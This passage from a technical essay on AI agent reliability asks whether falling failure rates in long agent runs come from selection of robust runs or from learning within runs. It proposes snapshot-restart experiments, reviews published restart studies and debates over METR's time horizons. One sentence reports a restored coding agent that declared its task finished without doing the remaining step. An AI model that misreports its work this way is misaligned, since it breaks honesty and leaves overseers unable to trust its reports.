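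In the two-type pool, 99.6% of the runs that reach day 60 are robust, so nearly all the snapshots come from robust runs. A robust copy survives 20 days with probability exp(−0.01 × 20), so if selection is the only effect, about 82% of the copies should survive that long.

Now suppose that all runs are alike and that each learns at the same pace, producing the same pooled curve. Reaching day 60 was then pure luck. The copies are back on day 10, before most of the learning, and their chance of surviving to day 30 is

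S(30) / S(10) = 0.395 / 0.636 = 62%

The same snapshots allow two more comparisons:

| Where the copies start | Survive 20 days if only selection operates | Survive 20 days if all runs learn alike |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 of runs that reached day 60 | 82% | 62% |
| Day 10 of runs that failed between days 10 and 60 | 47% | 62% |
| Day 60 | 82% | 82% |

Comparing the first two rows shows whether long-lived runs were already different on day 10. The first and last rows cover the same runs at different times, so any improvement between them is a within-run change. If selection and learning both operate, the value in the first row should fall between 62% and 82%.

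The experiment should record when each copy fails, not only whether it lasts 20 days. Zhao points out that pairs of pass-or-fail results of equal length give only part of the information that two failure times would. This is why working out the baseline from METR's results again requires a condition on average frailty.

### Which part of a run makes it robust?

A run's advantage could come from the agent's notes and conversation or from the state of the business, such as its cash, stock and suppliers. To separate these, researchers can make a second set of copies in which they restore the business exactly as it was but delete the notes and conversation.

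If copies of the long-lived runs still survive 82% of the time after the deletion, their robustness comes from the business, but if their survival drops, the notes or the conversation were helping. Copies of the short-lived runs might do better, which would suggest that false notes had made those runs fragile. Zhao's arithmetic test gives a simple example of a restart that helps. A model did better on the second half of a task when it started afresh from the correct value.

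Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, restarted coding agents in a similar way, restoring the machine but giving the agent a fresh context. In one task, the essential progress was in a database that the usual record of code changes leaves out. Agents succeeded in four of five attempts from a full snapshot, and in none of five when they received only the code changes or started from scratch. In the one failed attempt from a full snapshot, the database was there, but the agent declared the task finished without doing the remaining step. Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots the experiment used.

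A new agent also has to work out what its predecessor was doing. In one of Graviet and Shah's runs, the restarted agent used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful attempt from scratch used about 90,000 over 11. Deleting the notes could therefore lower survival even if the notes contained nothing useful about avoiding failure.

Researchers could reduce this problem by swapping notes instead of deleting them. They would give the business from a short-lived run the general lessons from a long-lived run, and vice versa, but leave each business its own list of orders and debts. If the lessons are what make a run robust, the first business should become more robust and the second less so.

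Deleting an agent's file may also fail to remove the belief recorded in it. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of models' written reasoning, found that models often regenerate an idea after researchers remove the sentence that contained it. An agent that loses a note about a late supplier may write it again after looking at the order history, so researchers would need to check what the copies write.

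### What the copies can miss

A snapshot captures only differences that exist when researchers take it. Suppose a run finds a reliable supplier by luck on day 25. Most copies started from its day-10 snapshot will not find that supplier, but all copies started from its day-60 snapshot will have it. The table above would show an improvement within the run, although the agent learned nothing.

The earlier pool in which half the runs never fail shows how large this effect can be. Three explanations produced exactly the same survival curve, but they predict different results for day-10 copies of runs that reached day 60:

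| Explanation | Copies that survive 20 days |
|---|---|
| No run changes, and half were safe from the start | 99.8% |
| Some runs reach a safe state by luck | 84% |
| Every run learns | 77% |

A mixture of selection and learning could also produce the middle figure. Snapshots every ten days would show when the copies of one run begin to do better, and researchers could then look at what happened just before. Extra snapshots may be useful when an agent makes its plans. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled models' reasoning sentence by sentence and found that sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty affected the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did.

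Copying the state can also be difficult. In a vending simulation, the state includes the agent's conversation and files, pending deliveries, unread emails and the memory of any other agent in the market. *RippleCP* (2026) saved coding agents' files and visible history in about four seconds and restored them in about ten, but it did not capture running programs or open tool sessions. *SPROUT* (2026) avoids this problem by forbidding background programs and saving the whole disk with the matching conversation after every turn.

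Without a snapshot function, researchers can replay the recorded actions from the beginning. As *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) notes, this requires an environment that responds identically each time and external systems that can be reset. A real shop meets neither requirement, since its customers and suppliers cannot be returned to an earlier state.

Restarting can itself cause failures. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) simulated a year in a community of agents, and one run ended in week 21 because resuming it had become too slow. Researchers should therefore restart some copies unchanged and check whether they fail as often as uninterrupted runs.

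### How many runs would the test need?

Suppose researchers choose 20 long-lived and 20 short-lived runs and restart four copies of each from day 10, making 160 short copies. If the two-type pool is right, the expected survival rates are 82% for copies of the long-lived runs and 47% for copies of the short-lived ones, and the researchers have roughly a nine in ten chance of finding a significant difference. Since 28% of runs reach day 60, they would need about 73 original runs to find 20 long-lived ones. The analysis must treat the four copies of a snapshot as one cluster because they share the same state.

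This is easy because the hazards differ tenfold. If they were 4% and 2% a day, the expected rates would be 62% and 55%. The same test would need more than 300 snapshots per group with four copies each, or about 110 with twenty copies each. A small study that finds no difference could therefore rule out only large differences in frailty.

### What published restarts have measured

The closest published experiment is on coding agents. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 47 failed runs of an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and restarted copies of each run from many points. The tasks were real software bugs that the agent had fixed in two to six of eight attempts. At each point, the researchers ran 8 to 32 copies and used the share that succeeded to estimate the run's chance of success. Tracing one run took 331 copies on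 average.

The chance of success usually fell long before the end of the run. The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first code edit. Typically the agent had just read something and adopted a wrong diagnosis. A single step accounted for at least half of the loss in 17 runs, and the loss was spread over several steps in the other 30. A weaker agent showed much the same pattern in 60 further runs.

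This is good evidence that runs of one agent on one task can differ in lasting ways, and that the differences can arise early. It also suggests that a run may become fragile after it starts, which a model with frailty fixed at time zero does not describe. But Shen and colleagues traced only failed runs, and the curves for failed runs have to end at zero. To find out whether surviving runs become safer, researchers would have to restart successful runs too.

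The experiment also had practical limits. Shen and colleagues replayed the recorded commands to reproduce each run's original state. This worked for 74% of the runs they tried, and they dropped the rest. Each copy had only the steps that its original run had left, and 31% of the copies ran out of steps.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examined this problem of shrinking budgets in the written reasoning of two small models on 89 mathematics problems. When the copies' success rate rose suddenly, it was often only because the remaining work now fit within the token limit. Continuing did better than starting afresh in all nine comparisons that exactly matched total tokens, but fresh attempts usually caught up when given more tokens. In a business simulation, copies from day 10 and day 60 should therefore run for the same number of days, not to a common end date.

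*E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, comes closer to a long business run. Its researchers restarted the simulation from day 60 and ran it for 14 more days, with the full system and with each of three components removed. Without the random choice between possible outcomes, the share of actions that did not turn out as the simulated person intended fell from 49% to 19%. However, they ran one continuation per condition and measured behaviour rather than failure.

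None of these experiments compares early copies of long-lived and short-lived runs, so the test for selection in a long business simulation still has to be done.

### Cheaper evidence from ordinary runs

The logs of ordinary runs already contain repeated failures if researchers count mistakes that do not end the run, such as trying to restock before a delivery arrives. Suppose the hazards in the two-type pool apply to these mistakes. A run that makes its first mistake within ten days then has a 56% chance of making another in the next ten days, compared with 25% for a run whose first mistake takes longer. If all runs were alike and the risk started afresh after each mistake, both figures would be 36%.

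Such mistakes also show change over time without a selection effect, as long as every run stays in the count. But they may not meet Honoré's condition that the first period does not affect the second, because an agent may learn from a mistake or the mistake may lead to others. The rate of small mistakes may also be only weakly related to the risk of bankruptcy.

An analyst could also add an early warning sign, such as the errors in CEO-Bench's cash forecasts, to a regression for the daily hazard. A perfect sign would split the two-type pool into two groups with flat hazards, but a sign that is right 80% of the time leaves most of the decline in place. By day 30, the hazard falls by about 65% among the runs marked as fragile and by 59% among the others, compared with 72% in the whole pool. An analyst might mistake the remaining decline for learning. Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation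 of the proportional hazards model in the presence of unobserved heterogeneity*, found more generally that leaving out a relevant covariate makes the baseline hazard appear to fall more, or rise less, than it does.

An early sign may also reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the state of the run. In one of Bulut's analyses, a predictor based on the first few tokens of a model's reasoning ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 85% of the time across different problems. Among attempts at the same problem, it did no better than chance. Researchers should therefore test early signs on repeated runs of one agent in one simulation.

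Asking a model to find the first mistake in a log is not a reliable substitute. Shen and colleagues restarted copies just before and just after the steps that four models had marked, and the chance of success did not drop at two thirds of those steps. GPT-6 Astra also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

### Why a fitted frailty model is not proof

The easiest option is to fit a frailty model to existing failure times. This gives an estimate of the frailty variance and a margin of error, but both depend on what the analyst assumes about the baseline hazard.

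In an example from Heckman and Taber, a falling Weibull hazard combined with a frailty that has a finite average produces the same survival curves as a constant hazard combined with a frailty that has an infinite average. The analyst gets a unique answer only by ruling out infinite averages in advance. In simulations they review, a flexible method estimated the baseline and covariate effects well and predicted new failure times accurately, but it estimated the distribution of frailty poorly, so a good fit is weak evidence about frailty.

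Adding runs may reduce the error very slowly. In the worst case that Heckman and Taber describe, precision improves only with the logarithm of the sample size, so going from 100 runs to 10,000 would halve the error. *The Singularity of the Information Matrix of the Mixed Proportional Hazard Model* (Ridder and Woutersen, 2003) restores the usual rate of improvement by assuming that the baseline hazard is neither zero nor infinite near the start. A simulated company with $1 million in the bank violates that assumption if it cannot go bankrupt in its first days.

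The model can also have the wrong form. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) used labour-market and price data with two observations per individual, which let them test whether frailty acts as a fixed multiplier on a shared baseline. They rejected that assumption. Margins of error do not cover this kind of mistake. When Zhao fitted a flexible frailty model to one set of arithmetic runs, the shape k was 7.45 (interval 5.85 to 9.4) from end-of-task results and 4.20 (4.0 to 4.45) from the steps within runs, and the two intervals do not overlap.

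An estimate of frailty variance can look precise even when no frailty exists. Suppose all runs are identical and learn at the same pace, each with a daily hazard of 0.01/(1 + 0.01t) after t days, so the true frailty variance is zero. An analyst who fits a gamma frailty model with a constant baseline hazard will get a perfect fit and an estimated variance of 1, because the two models have the same survival curve. With a large sample, the confidence interval around that estimate will be narrow.

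## What does the answer change for forecasts, restarts and deployment?

Someone who only wants to predict how long a run will last doesn't need to know why the pooled hazard falls. In the earlier pool, half the runs have a hazard of 10% a day and half 1%, and a new run has a 40% chance of lasting 30 days. A run that has already lasted 30 days has a 70% chance of lasting 30 more:

S(60) / S(30) = 0.276 / 0.395 = 0.70

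This calculation uses only the pooled survival curve, so the answer is the same even if all runs are alike and each becomes safer by learning. It assumes that conditions stay the same and that nobody knows anything else about the run. The cause of the falling failure rate matters once an operator intervenes, such as by restarting a run, copying it or dividing its work.

### Restart or roll back?

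Suppose a run fails on day 5, and the operator has a snapshot from just before the failure. The operator can continue from the snapshot with new random numbers or start a new run from scratch.

If selection explains the curve, starting a new run after a failure is better than rolling back. A run that fails on day 5 is fragile 86% of the time, so the restored run has only a 14% chance of lasting another 30 days, compared with 40% for a new run. If all runs learn alike, the failure was bad luck and rolling back is better, because the restored run keeps its five days of experience and has a 47% chance of lasting another 30 days.

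Even under selection, restarting loses its advantage after about day 26. By then, so few fragile runs remain that most failures come from robust ones.

An operator may also restart a run that is doing well, perhaps to clear a long conversation. The table gives the chance of going 60 days without a failure.

| What the operator does on day 30 | Only selection operates | All runs learn alike |
|---|---|---|
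| Lets the run continue | 28% | 28% |
| Starts a new run from scratch | 16% | 16% |
| Starts a new run with the old run's notes | 16% | 28% |

The last row assumes that everything a run learns is in its notes, and that under selection the notes are unrelated to robustness. Either assumption could be wrong. If false notes make some runs fragile, a survivor's notes could help a new run even though no run became safer over time. A new business may also have different suppliers, which would make some of the old notes misleading.

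Short trials are useful under selection. A ten-day trial removes 63% of the fragile runs and only 10% of the robust ones, and the survivors have a 54% chance of lasting another 30 days. But the operator has to deploy the surviving runs themselves, with their saved state, because a blank run of the same agent is a new draw from the whole mix and gains nothing from the trial. Under learning, the survivors do just as well because they have had ten days of practice, not because the trial removed worse runs.

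The cause also affects how risky it is to copy a successful run. Suppose an operator makes ten copies of one run that has lasted 30 days. Under either explanation, seven copies will last another 30 days on average. But under selection, the original has a 6% chance of being fragile, and if it is, all ten copies are fragile too. The chance that all ten fail within 30 days is therefore about 4%, compared with less than one in 100,000 if all runs learn alike. Copying several different survivors would reduce this risk.

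### Does a fresh agent always start at high risk?

Hamilton compared hazard rates that fall over time to human life, in which infants are at high risk and those who survive have a long period of low risk. An argument about the economics of AI agents builds on this comparison. If agents are most likely to fail when they start, dividing a long project among fresh agents repeats the high-risk early period with each one. It would then be better for one agent to keep retrying the whole project, and a team of agents could not carry out plans too long for any one of them.

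If an agent's success follows a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours, it completes 63% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If every run follows this curve, the chance that eight fresh agents all succeed at an hour's work each is 0.633⁸, or about 2.6%.

If κ is below 1 because tasks differ, this calculation is wrong. The 63% is an average over easy and hard tasks, but the parts of one project are probably similar in difficulty. The table shows three explanations of the same success curve, assuming that the parts share the project's frailty and that each agent hands over its work perfectly.

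| Hazard within each project | One agent for eight hours | Eight fresh agents, one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6), all projects equally hard | 20% | 2.6% |
| Constant (k = 1), projects differ | 20% | 20% |
| Rising (k = 2), projects differ | 20% | 43% |

If the difficulties of the parts were unrelated, eight fresh agents would succeed only 2.6% of the time, even with constant hazards. But a single agent working through the same parts would do no better, so splitting the project would still not lower the chance of success.

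Fresh agents therefore do not always have a high initial failure rate, and in Zhao's arithmetic experiments a fresh start even reduced errors.

Part of the argument still holds. Average success falls as projects get longer, whatever the reason, so long projects need more attempts and more human checking. Handing work over to a fresh agent also takes effort.

But retrying the whole project is less effective than the argument assumes. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would produce at least one success 90% of the time. If the curve comes from constant hazards that differ between projects, that chance is only 56%, because every attempt at the hardest projects is very likely to fail. Planning for five attempts per success would be far too optimistic for those projects.

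Splitting a project does help in all three cases if someone checks each part and has an agent redo it when it is wrong. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a project in a single eight-hour attempt. Without intermediate checks, the project takes five attempts on average, or about 40 hours of work measured in human time. With a check after each hour, it takes about 13 hours if the hazard falls as in the first row, and about 10 if the hazard is constant. These figures exclude checking time, which could cost more than the agents.

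The economic argument also treats κ as a fixed property of today's models that would fall only if models could learn on the job. A drop in κ would then be a warning that agents could soon carry out month-long plans. But if κ mostly reflects how much tasks differ, a change in the test suite could lower it without any change in the agents. A drop in the hazard within runs of the same task would be a better warning sign.

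### How can one agent have two 80% horizons?

Differences between tasks also affect what a reliability figure means. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who answered questions of unequal difficulty. The probability that an AI completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

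where θ is the AI's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, but it also has a random part, so two one-hour tasks can differ.

An 80% horizon can then mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. Suppose an AI succeeds 95% of the time on three quarters of half-hour tasks and never on the rest. Half an hour is within its typical horizon but beyond its marginal one, because it completes only 71% of half-hour tasks overall. At 50%, the easy and hard tasks balance out, so the two horizons are the same.

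For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstate what AIs can do by roughly a factor of ten.

Researchers connected with METR disputed this in the comments. One pointed out that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, easy and hard, which should bring its figure closer to the marginal horizon. Moss withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but doubted that it computes the marginal one either. A similar model built by a statistician who works with METR gave marginal 80% horizons for recent leading models that were about twice METR's figures, not a tenth of them.

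The statistician suspected that the tenfold gap between the two horizons came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss treated these times as exact, so an error in a task's recorded time looks like a difference in its difficulty. This would make the spread between tasks too large and the marginal horizon too short. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them. The distinction between the two horizons is sound, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the analyst handles the estimated times.

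A company with a varied stream of work needs the marginal horizon, because it cannot choose only tasks of average difficulty. A company that repeats one job needs the success rate on that job, which may be close to 0% or 100%, and it would learn more from a few trial runs than from either horizon. It probably can't rely on the agent to predict which jobs will succeed. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that agents' stated confidence has come closer to their average accuracy, but that agents have not consistently improved at telling which tasks they will solve.

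### Which forecasts depend on the failure model?

The choice of curve moderately affects METR's published horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and those of its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. On a set of mathematical programming problems, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential and logistic curves ranked the models similarly and gave 50% horizons of the same order of magnitude.

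The growth rate of the 50% horizon is less sensitive to modelling choices. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate, despite the disagreement about 80% horizons. ErnestScribbler changed how human times were treated rather than the failure curve. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

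The growth rate is stable because changing the method usually moves all the models' horizons by similar factors. If the shape of the curve stays the same from model to model, the 99% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. But that fraction depends on the curve, so the curve also affects when the 99% horizon reaches a given length.

For example, if the 50% horizon starts at two hours and doubles every 4.3 months, the 99% horizon reaches one hour after 22 months with a constant hazard, 30 months with a log-logistic curve (β = 0.83) and 39 months with a Weibull curve (κ = 0.6). These forecasts concern averages over tasks, so they do not depend on whether selection or learning produced the curve.

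Forecasts also depend on which of Moss's two definitions of the 80% horizon is used. If horizons keep growing exponentially, the typical 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 and the marginal one in October 2030. If growth accelerates along a quadratic curve, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029. The choice of growth curve therefore matters about as much as the definition, and both curves fit the data about equally well.

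METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That similarity is weak evidence, because the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one. As METR acknowledged in its January note, a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. An AI's 80% horizon can even fall when it gets better at very long tasks. This matters because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

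Even the 50% trend needs careful interpretation. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, so that readers can see where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty.

### What should evaluators publish?

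*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises evaluations that focus on a single metric, because one metric does not show whether agents behave consistently across runs and fail predictably. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, 2026) likewise calls for evaluators to report reliability alongside capability. But separating selection from learning requires the records used to calculate the score, even when the reliability score is a good one.

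Evaluators should publish every run individually, including those that failed or reached the cut-off. Summary figures were enough to reconstruct CEO-Bench's survival times only because each model had just three runs.

The record of each run should include a failure time and the reason the run ended. In a simulation, the time should be in both messages and simulated days, because the hazard can fall on one scale but not the other. The record should also include token use, because researchers at Princeton University find that it varies greatly between runs.

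For pass-or-fail tests, evaluators should run each task several times and publish the results by task, including tasks that every agent solves and tasks that none solves. They should include each run's start time so that analysts can check for shared faults. They should also report whether each human completion time was measured or estimated, and how many people tried the task and failed.

Checkpoints are the most useful addition for long runs. At fixed steps, the evaluator would record whether the run was still on track and save the agent's notes and the state of its environment. Even a yes-or-no record would show roughly when each run went wrong, and complete snapshots would let other researchers carry out the restart test for selection.
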